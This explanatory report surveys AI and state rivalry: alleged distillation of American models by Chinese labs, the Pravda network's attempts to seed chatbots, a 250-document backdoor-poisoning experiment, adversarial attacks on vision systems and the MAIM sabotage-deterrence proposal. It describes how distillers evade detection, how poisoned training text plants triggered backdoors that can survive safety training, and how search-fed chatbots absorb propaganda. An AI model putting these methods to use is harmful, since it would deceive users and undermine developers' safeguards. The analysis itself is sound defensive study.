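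Later versions explain some of this. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and several updates to V3 during the year, and these could have used answers from models newer than the originals. But the list also includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, so DeepSeek could not have distilled either by the middle of the year. The agencies may have listed every model that DeepSeek used over a longer period and linked them all to its two best-known products.

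The agencies are also careless with model names. OpenAI has never sold a "GPT-4 Nano", though it sold GPT-4.1 nano. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, but that is one of OpenAI's open-weight models, so learning from it hardly counts as taking restricted capabilities. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's report two days later describes only Z.ai as trying to distill Fable, although the agencies may have had other information.

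The advisory is poor evidence for the popular claim that DeepSeek built the original R1 by copying, though this doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent. The section on DeepSeek doesn't explain how the agencies know what they claim, and Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* complains that they published no evidence. The newspaper is close to the Chinese government, but the agencies should at least get the dates right if they want readers to take their claims on trust.

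### China's reply

A spokesperson for China's embassy called the White House's April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The Commerce Ministry responded more fully on 9 September, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry called the charge baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. It said that American developers had openly distilled Chinese models, and that it was a double standard to call the practice an attack only when Chinese companies do it. It promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Four of the accused companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of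 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the accusers admit it. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models. But the publishers of those models invite people to use them, while Anthropic forbids access from China. The copiers allegedly got in with false identities and stolen payment details, which would be fraud however they used the answers.

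The law is less clear about the copying itself. Using a model's answers to train a competitor can break a contract with the developer, but distillation as such is not illegal. Complaining about copying is also awkward for American AI companies, which have faced copying claims of their own. Fortune (2026), which asks where theft ends and industry practice begins, notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books it had downloaded.

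### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' AI development. Anthropic says more cautiously that the companies' advances depend on it "in significant part". Outside observers who agree mostly rely on the same accusations. Just Security, for example, cites American developers' disclosures in concluding that China's apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". An analyst in ASIS International is more detached, writing that such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

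The amounts of data give some reason to doubt the stronger claim. The agencies say that six companies extracted billions of tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, so even 100 billion tokens of Claude's answers would be less than 1% of the total. Most of V3's knowledge about the world must have come from somewhere else, although some ordinary web pages in its training data may well contain text that American models generated.

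A small number of good examples can greatly change a model's behaviour late in its training, so the amount of data copied is a poor measure of its importance. The Chinese companies concentrated on skills that developers teach at that stage, such as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Distillation probably explains part of how quickly Chinese models acquired these skills, but much less of their underlying general ability.

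The Reuters investigation similarly concludes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The researchers in Shanghai warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. American officials sometimes find these limits reassuring. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". That would be true of a company that only distilled, but a company can put what it saves by copying into its own research.

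A fair test would be to train the same model twice, once with answers from American models and once without, and compare the results. The Chinese companies could run this test most easily, but they have no reason to publish the result.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

The agencies recommend that American developers detect suspicious use, alter their answers to suspected copiers, and share what they learn.

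To detect copying, developers look for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, subscriptions with far more use than one person could manage, and accounts that share payment methods or send similar prompts at the same times. Many honest users match one of these descriptions. A researcher who tests a model on 10,000 questions sends repetitive prompts, and a start-up's new account may be busy from the first day. Anthropic can ask users it suspects to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. These checks are a nuisance for most people and worse for those with a good reason to stay anonymous. Copying is also harder to investigate when customers pay a developer not to keep their conversations.

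Detection doesn't keep a determined copier out for long. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

Altering the answers is meant to make copying less worthwhile. The agencies suggest subtle changes, so that the copier trains on worse material without noticing. A developer could leave out reasoning steps or give a weaker solution. Legitimate users could also receive these answers, because proxy networks mix copiers with students and programmers, and Moonshot's customers didn't know they were using Claude. A customer who loses an account can appeal, but one who secretly receives worse answers may never find out. The agencies also warn that copiers have built systems to check for spoiled answers, so the changes might mislead a student but not a company that tests for them.

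A developer can instead change what all users receive. Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, which makes the transcripts less useful for training but also prevents honest users from seeing how the model reached its answer. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new accounts on its programming interface from altering the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, a common way to make the model reveal it. Developers who edit long conversations for ordinary reasons will have to find another way. Hiding the reasoning also has weaknesses. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) says that in October 2026 the security company Xint reported a flaw in how OpenAI's systems condense long conversations, which let researchers move reasoning from one model to another.

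Z.ai's campaign shows why developers should share intelligence. The company tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. If a developer defends only itself, the copier may move to another company's model. Sharing also lets companies recognise a campaign that each of them sees only in part. The drawback is that developers give competitors and the government information about customers, including some who turn out to have done nothing wrong.

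Uren doubts that any of this will have much effect, because the grey market makes too much money from ordinary users to disappear. He thinks only a near-total ban on access would work, and that would take the models away from everyone else. He considers penalising particular companies more promising, but in June 2026 the American government, afraid of angering Beijing, held back from putting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist.

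A company may not need an account to copy a model. Anthropic says that SenseTime trained on conversations it had bought from data vendors, who got them from services through which ordinary people were using Claude. The copying could not be detected when those people asked their questions because it had not yet happened.

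## Manipulating AI systems through their data and inputs

AI developers need so much text that they can't check where all of it comes from. A developer that gathers pages from the open web may train on some that a hostile government planted there. Russia is the main suspect. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year that hardly anyone reads, apparently to get its claims into AI systems. Researchers have found those claims in chatbots' answers but disagree widely about how often this happens. Governments can also try to mislead AI systems, including military ones, that rely on cameras and other sensors, though few such cases are public.

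### The Pravda network and its owner

In February 2024 VIGINUM (2024), the French agency that tracks foreign manipulation online, described 193 sites on the same infrastructure and named the operation "Portal Kombat". The network later spread to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, among other countries. Its sites carry almost no original content. They republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

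Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day. Pulse-Z cites estimates of 6,000 a day in 2024 and as many as 23,000 a day in May 2025. The German site, by contrast, published more than 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

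The evidence about who built the sites is good. VIGINUM traced them to TigerWeb, a web-development company in Russian-occupied Crimea founded by Yevgeny Shevchenko. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) reports that archived copies of two early sites displayed TigerWeb's logo. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Shevchenko and his company, as its diplomatic service, the EEAS, announced.

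It is less clear whether the Russian state directs the network. Shevchenko worked briefly for a state IT company in Crimea, according to a biography by Russian exiles that Centrum.cz summarises. DFRLab reports "dubious links" between him and the Russian-backed government there. VIGINUM suggested that TigerWeb might be working for a client, but could not identify one. A company that republishes propaganda in dozens of languages for almost no readers probably has a sponsor. The state therefore seems more likely to support the network than merely to tolerate it, but nobody has publicly shown who pays for it.

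### Whether the articles are for machines

The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with false stories so that large language models (LLMs) will repeat them. The group recalls in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that the sites were so hard for people to use that machines seemed to be the intended audience. According to figures cited by The Decoder, one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

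There are other explanations. The network can't have begun as a plan to influence chatbots, because TigerWeb's founder registered dozens of its domains between April and December 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that November. A propaganda site may also have few readers simply because it is bad. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) warns that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, a good reason to discount Dougan's boast.

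A different operation provides better evidence of intent. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under American, British and EU sanctions. The agency planned imitation Wikipedias, reference sites for AI companies to scrape, and more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. A Kremlin communications official appears in the leaked chats. These are a contractor's plans, not results, but they show that people close to the Kremlin take the idea seriously.

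### Two ways into a chatbot's answer

The network's claims can reach a chatbot through its training data. A developer's software copies a page from the web, the page gets past the developer's filters, and the model learns from it. One article has a tiny effect, but the model can learn a claim as common knowledge if it appears on hundreds of sites. Developers usually remove near-identical copies, which limits the effect of repeating a claim. If a false claim gets through, the model may repeat it without a source until the developer retrains the model.

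The claims can also arrive through live web search. The chatbot searches for the user's question, reads some of the results, and writes an answer from them, usually with links. A new page can therefore change an answer the same day it is published. The Pravda sites use the same tricks as commercial websites to rank highly in searches, and VIGINUM documented people systematically adding links to those sites in Wikipedia articles, according to Riddle. Wikipedia matters for both routes because developers train on it and chatbots search it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Gemini and ChatGPT used Pravda content without disclosing the network's links to Russia.

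Outsiders can see a chatbot's links but not its training data. Most of the evidence is therefore about live search.

### Why the measurements range from 5% to 70%

An audit by Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Most news reports cite this figure. Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots a few weeks later and found a rate of 5%.

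Other researchers have studied Russian sources more broadly. In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked chatbots about the war in Ukraine. The British think tank Demos tested claims from a Russian foundation under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose claims that mainstream news had hardly covered. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, used answers collected during Latvia's parliamentary election.

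| Test | Sample | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 chatbots | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | 13 questions on Russian claims, 10 of them narrow | 5% supported the claim, 8% cited Pravda |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 4 chatbots, 300 answers | Neutral and loaded questions in five languages | 18% cited Russian state-linked sources, with only two links to Pravda |
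| Demos, July 2026 | 5 models, 3,000 answers | Claims from one Russian foundation | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 models, 256 answers | Contested claims with little mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, some with caveats |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 4 AI search assistants, 18,263 answers | The Latvian election | 34.6% of answers in Russian cited hostile-state sources, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

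Scoring explains part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its scoring rules, and that it counted answers that mentioned a claim only to label it disinformation. GDI also counted any answer that repeated a claim, but recorded how the model presented it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral Large in 48%. These are about 20% and 34% of all their answers, which is still high.

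The choice of questions probably matters more. Alyukov and colleagues asked three general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited Pravda. All 34 citations were in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite these sites mainly in "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

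GDI gives an example of a data void. Russian state media reported that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and mainstream news did not cover the claim. GDI asked Mistral about it eight times. Some answers stated the capture as fact, some attributed it to Russia's defence ministry with or without a warning, and some did not repeat it. Claude reported the claim but added that it could find only Russian state media as a source.

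Data voids and deliberate manipulation can occur together, because any invented event starts out as a data void. Newspapers don't report that a village wasn't captured until somebody claims it was. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure stories, while the Pravda network copies everything. But a network that copies everything will fill many voids without looking for them.

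Gemini gave 14 of the study's 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never cited Pravda. Across all the chatbots, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini's errors may have come from other websites or its training data, or Gemini may have made them up. The study therefore can't rule out grooming through training data, which would leave no link in the answer.

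The Latvian results fit the data-void explanation less well. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the assistants cited hostile-state sources most often on well-documented topics. Pravda made up only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest were openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual, and the citation rate did not rise before the election, which suggests that the citations came from the assistants' ordinary choice of sources rather than a campaign. The user's language does more than data voids to explain why a chatbot cites Russian state media, though data voids may explain why it cites Pravda.

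None of these tests shows how often ordinary people see Russian claims, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how often users ask this kind of question. The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbots in the EU give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month, or roughly one for every 900 residents. It multiplied survey results by Google search trends to get this figure, so the estimate is little better than an informed guess.

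A government can more easily put propaganda in a chatbot's answers if its own companies make the chatbot. The researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi asked Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, seven questions about the war. According to Centrum.cz, 86% of Alice's answers in Russian supported Kremlin propaganda.

### The experiment with 250 documents

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how much poisoned text an attacker needs to give a model a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They added documents to the training data that began with ordinary text, continued with a rare trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish. These documents were meant to make each model produce gibberish in response to the trigger.

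One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked on models of every size. This was surprising because the larger models had seen far more clean text. The 13-billion-weight model trained on about 260 billion tokens and the smallest model on 12 billion, so the 250 documents made up a share of the larger model's data more than 20 times smaller. If success had depended on this share, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the larger model. A likely explanation is that the trigger appeared nowhere else, so the additional clean text did not change what the model learned about it.

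The 250-document experiment is better evidence about backdoors than about propaganda, because a nonsense trigger has nothing to compete with in the training data, while a false claim about Ukraine has to compete with everything else there about Ukraine. Centrum.cz therefore overstates the result when its article on Pravda cites the experiment as showing that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model.

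The study also leaves open how dangerous such a backdoor could be. The researchers chose gibberish because it is harmless and easy to measure. A state would more likely want a model that writes insecure code for certain users, which may take many more examples to teach. Frontier models also have far more than 13 billion weights. And the main experiment stopped after pre-training, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found that some backdoors do survive safety training, but they had full control of the training when they put those in.

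### Keeping poisoned text out

The experiment makes filtering look harder. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned pages, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to publish 25,000. The Pravda network produces that many articles in two or three days. Excluding whole websites works better than judging pages one at a time, until the attacker moves to new sites or gets the material into Wikipedia. Developers can also search their data for strange text, which should catch gibberish but not a fluent false article. After training, they can test for odd behaviour, though they have to guess what triggers it.

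Live search is easier to fix because a developer can block a site without retraining anything. When GDI blocked 191 sites in a test on Claude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed. The sample is too small to prove that blocking is useless. Similar claims were probably available on other sites. Maristany de las Casas, for example, found ChatGPT citing an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, from an Azerbaijani website that had reposted it.

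He recommends that AI companies share a register of state-linked sources and either block them or label them clearly. Labels seem better for openly Russian media, because a user may have good reason to ask what Russia's defence ministry claims. Alyukov and colleagues would also like search engines to warn users about data voids, and reliable news organisations to fill them. That would help with topics people often ask about, but no newsroom can answer 10,000 articles a day. A chatbot can tell users when only one side's media support a claim, as Claude did with Volnoye, even if no one has debunked the story yet.

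### Stickers on the road

Adversarial examples work on a finished system, so the attacker needs no access to its training data. In a very simple image classifier, the score for a label such as "stop sign" is a weighted sum of the image's colour values:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If the attacker shifts every value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). A small photograph has about 150,000 colour values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and each value moves by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score rises by 15, but a person would see no difference. Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes in a similar enough way for the attack to work.

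In 2019 Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese company Tencent, demonstrated such attacks on a Tesla. The team showed a specially computed image to the car's camera, and the windscreen wipers started on a dry day. Then they put three small stickers on the road. The car's Autopilot system mistook them for a lane marking and steered towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that a driver could take over at any time. The team was looking for flaws to report, and no government was involved. The team had studied that version of Tesla's software in detail, which an enemy can't always do. However, attacks are also possible on systems whose workings are hidden.

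### What is known about military AI

The Belfer Center study compares adversarial examples to the inflatable tanks that the Allies used before D-Day to make Germany expect an invasion at Calais. Unlike the tanks, a pattern that fools a machine does not have to look like anything to a person.

There is no well-documented public case of a state defeating an enemy's military AI with a computed adversarial example or poisoned data. There are public examples of simpler tricks, such as Russia laying car tyres on the wings of its bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. It isn't clear how much they have helped. Ukrainian drones destroyed several bombers in June 2025, some with tyres on them, but human pilots did much of the steering.

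Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes how Marines tested a robot that DARPA's engineers had trained to detect people. They needed no knowledge of its software to evade it. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot missed all of them, apparently because it had learned to recognise people walking.

As with stolen model weights, the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. An army that learns how to fool an enemy's system will want to keep the method secret until a war, and an army whose own system fails will not publicize the failure.

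DARPA announced its GARD programme in 2019 to develop defences against deception, and researchers it funded published tools for testing those defences. A common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it on the altered inputs. This helps more against attacks like those used in training than against new ones, and it often makes the model somewhat worse on ordinary images. Combining a camera with radar or heat sensors can also help, since a sticker that fools a camera is unlikely to fool radar. DARPA's later SABER programme is building a red team to attack AI systems under battlefield conditions.

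### Does the 2018 advice to militaries still hold?

In 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, published advice for militaries. It warned that attackers could easily fool AI systems, that these systems would run on insecure computers, that those trained by trial and error behaved unpredictably, and that rival automated weapons might react to each other and start a war by accident. EFF wanted armed forces to keep AI from choosing targets, firing weapons or making most command decisions until researchers solved these problems. It recommended that they use AI for logistics, maintenance and cyber defence, share research on reliability openly, and talk to rival militaries about preventing accidents.

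The technical warning still holds. Researchers have no general defense against adversarial examples, and accidental escalation is a more pressing concern now that more weapons are automated. Sharing research on reliability also still makes sense because, as EFF pointed out, the United States would not benefit from Russian weapons that react unpredictably to something their designers never tested.

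EFF's advice to militaries about where to use AI needs revision. EFF told them to avoid AI systems that take in anything an adversary can influence, but also recommended AI for cyber defence, where the system has to examine malicious code that the adversary wrote. Using AI for office work is also less safe than it looked in 2018, because a language model that summarises reports or supplier emails is open to prompt injection.

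The war in Ukraine has also weakened the case for keeping AI out of weapons altogether. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones now use computer vision to steer themselves over the last stretch. A commander facing jamming is choosing between a drone that an enemy might fool and one that will probably miss. EFF's caution is more persuasive for systems that search for targets on their own, because no person has already chosen the target.

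## Sabotage of AI projects, and the proposal to deter rivals with it

An attacker who can't steal or fool a rival's model can still try to destroy the machines it runs on. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, apparently the first time any country had deliberately aimed air strikes at data centres. A year earlier, three American authors had argued that the threat of such attacks could stop governments from racing to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. The Gulf strikes are good evidence that an attacker can put a data centre out of action for a long time, but much weaker evidence that the threat would make anyone stop building one.

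### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at the Gulf states that host American bases. On Sunday 1 March, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the drones reached facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. AWS said that drones "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that another landed close enough to one in Bahrain to damage it. Some news reports say Iran hit all three. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from firefighting caused further damage in some places.

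AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centres, so that customers can carry on when one zone fails. The strikes took two of the UAE's three zones offline. Customers lost access to rented computers, file storage and databases. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 services were disrupted. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region had outages.

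Separate zones protect customers against accidents much better than against a war. Suppose, for illustration, that each zone has a 1% chance of failing in any month. If the failures are independent, two particular zones will fail in the same month about once in 10,000 months. But an enemy who has hit one zone may well aim at another. AWS later admitted that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", in a status update quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

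Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected a long recovery from the start. AWS advised customers in Bahrain to move their work elsewhere, and most had done so by April, when trouble in a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September, AWS gave up on restoring data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones, with no completion date. Its next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027, nearly a year after the first strike.

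Customers lost time and money, and those without a backup in another country also lost their data for good. Similarly, bombing an AI developer's data centre would destroy the chips, but the model would survive if a copy of its weights existed elsewhere.

### Whether Iran was aiming at AI

Iran had some reason to regard the Amazon data centres as military targets. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, writes that the American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions. Several news organisations reported that the military had used Claude to help identify targets in Iran. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran had attacked the Bahrain site deliberately, "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on the claim, and it is not publicly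 known whether the strikes interrupted any American military computing.

Iran gave a different reason in July, when its Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's data centre infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in response to American air strikes on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reported the claim but found no independent confirmation. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so even a successful strike would have interrupted little service, though it could have ruined equipment that Amazon still hoped to repair.

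The best example of a threat against an AI project came in April, when Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster of AI chips under construction in Abu Dhabi, as a possible target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, places the site near Al Dhafra Air Base. American troops use the base, so Iran may have had reasons besides AI for naming this site, too.

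Iran most likely chose Amazon because it is a famous American company that has large buildings within range and sells to the American military. AI may have made the buildings slightly more attractive as targets. There is no good evidence that Iran was trying to stop anyone from developing a more powerful model, and the services that failed were mostly ordinary ones that banks and shops use.

### The attack on DeepSeek's service

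An attacker can also block an AI service without damaging anything. DeepSeek restricted new registrations on 27 January 2025, while its app topped Apple's American download chart, and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks". The Chinese security company QAX described floods of junk traffic, which can overwhelm a service, and attempts to guess passwords. Chinese state media reported that the attacking IP addresses were in the United States.

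This is very weak evidence against the American government, because anyone in the world can route an attack through rented or hijacked American machines. QAX's researchers reported that botnets had joined in, and the operators of these networks of hijacked devices often rent them out. The culprit might have been an American agency, a criminal, a bored teenager or someone who had bet against the company. DeepSeek also had a sudden influx of real users, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of the disruption the attackers caused.

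### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In both these cases, the attacker disrupted an existing service. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers attacks to stop a rival from building something new. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it.

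The proposal rests on the premise that a government might not tolerate a rival's lead in AI. If the rival built superintelligence and kept control of it, it might invent weapons that made everyone else's useless, perhaps including nuclear weapons. If the rival lost control, the AI might threaten every country. A government that expects either outcome has a strong reason to interfere before the project is finished. Promises would not reassure it much. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

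The interference could begin quietly and become more severe:

1. Spies find out how far the project has got.
2. Hackers or insiders covertly sabotage it, for example by spoiling a training run so that the model comes out worse.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down the data centres' power or cooling.
4. Missiles or drones destroy the data centres.

Beyond these steps, the attacker could threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading powers are already in this position, whether or not they have noticed, because AI projects are so easy to sabotage. Their data centres are huge and give off a lot of heat, their security is poor, and they depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips. If every government understands that its rivals would wreck an all-out attempt at superintelligence, none will try, and nobody will have to carry out the threat.

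Under MAD a country retaliates after a nuclear attack, while under MAIM it attacks first, to prevent something it fears. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Because the aim is prevention, they argue, it doesn't matter much if the victim can't work out who sabotaged its project, since the project fails either way.

Under the proposal, governments would make deterrence by sabotage safer by agreeing on which kinds of research would provoke it, explaining which responses would come first, and letting each other check what they are doing. The arrangement is meant to last only some years, until governments can reach an agreement they can verify.

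### When an attack would be worth it

A simple model helps to test this reasoning. A state attacks if

p × s × H > C + r × R

Here p is the probability that the rival's project will do intolerable harm if nobody interferes, s is the chance that an attack prevents the harm, and H is the size of the harm. C is the direct cost of the attack, r is the chance of retaliation, and R is the damage it would do. All the numbers that follow are invented.

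Suppose a rival's AI project has a probability p of causing harm of 1,000. A missile strike costs 20 and has a 40% chance of provoking retaliation that costs 200, so its expected cost is 20 + 80 = 100. If the strike has a 50% chance of preventing the harm, its expected benefit is 500p, and the state gains on average from striking when p is above 20%. Quieter methods work less often but cost less.

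| Method | Chance of preventing the harm | Expected cost, including retaliation | Worth doing when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of training | 10% | 5 | 5% |
| Cyberattack on power and cooling | 25% | 30 | 12% |
| Missile strike | 50% | 100 | 20% |

Given these figures, a state would start sabotaging its rival while it still thought the danger unlikely, and would prefer missiles to a cyberattack only once p passed 28%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe roughly this sequence.

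A state that doesn't know how far its rivals have got can miss dangerous projects or strike harmless ones. If ten of 100 rival projects are dangerous and the state can't tell which, it puts p, the probability that a project is dangerous, at 10% for each and launches no strikes, so it misses all ten. If instead it has fairly good spies, who raise the alarm about eight of the ten dangerous projects and, by mistake, about nine of the 90 harmless ones, p after an alarm is 8/17, or 47%. The state then strikes all 17 projects, nine of which are harmless.

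Better information therefore does not always make strikes less likely. The state struck nobody when it had no spies, and with perfect spies it would strike only the ten dangerous projects, but with imperfect spies it makes serious mistakes.

The size of the harm matters just as much. If the state's leaders think a rival's superintelligence would be five times worse, with H at 5,000, a missile strike becomes worthwhile at a probability of only 4%. MAIM works only if governments believe that superintelligence could destroy them, since otherwise the threat to bomb a data centre isn't credible. But a government that believes this may bomb one on very weak evidence.

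### Whether the rival would stop

So far the model covers only the attacker, but deterrence also requires the rival to decide that the project isn't worth starting. Several critics doubt that a rival would decide this. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues point out that a government that gives up its project loses it just as surely as if the project were sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives. David Abecassis argues that sabotage would do too little harm to a determined rival to deter it.

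Some more invented numbers show how far this objection goes. Say that success would be worth 100 to the rival, that the project costs 10, and that sabotage would do another 5 of damage. With a probability q of successful sabotage, the rival can expect

(1 − q) × 100 − 10 − 5q

This is positive unless q is above about 86%, so the rival will keep going even if sabotage is much more likely than not. If the attacker could also inflict 100 of damage on other things the rival values, the rival would stop once q passed about 44%. But that is deterrence by punishment, which brings back many of the problems of nuclear deterrence that MAIM is supposed to avoid. The attacker would have to be willing to carry out the punishment, and the rival would have to know who was making the threat.

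Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to continue. The rival might choose safer methods of research to avoid provoking anyone. It would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it carried on through repeated warnings, everyone would know its intentions and could justify a stronger response. They also doubt that any government would go ahead whatever the consequences in these circumstances.

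This is a reasonable defence of having the threat, but it gives up part of the original claim, because a slower and better protected project is still going on. The UAE's reaction to Iran offers a little evidence about how threatened governments respond. According to the Reuters report, the UAE will probably replace a single campus of ten square miles with a network of data centres across the country. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* adds that officials are considering missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and sites inside mountains. Construction of the first phase continues, and G42, the company in charge, says work is going as planned.

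The comparison is imperfect because Iran was already at war and had not offered to spare the UAE's data centres if the UAE stopped building them. The threat may also have deterred customers. More than a year after OpenAI agreed to take a fifth of the campus, it had not signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. But the Emirati government responded by planning to disperse and fortify its data centres.

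### What spies can see, and where to draw the line

Jason Ross Arnold objects that governments can't observe each other's progress well, and that a sudden jump in ability could catch them by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this is dangerous, but say the problem exists in any race to superintelligence and is not particular to MAIM. They argue that governments would be suspicious of each other anyway, and that MAIM at least recommends inspections and regular talks.

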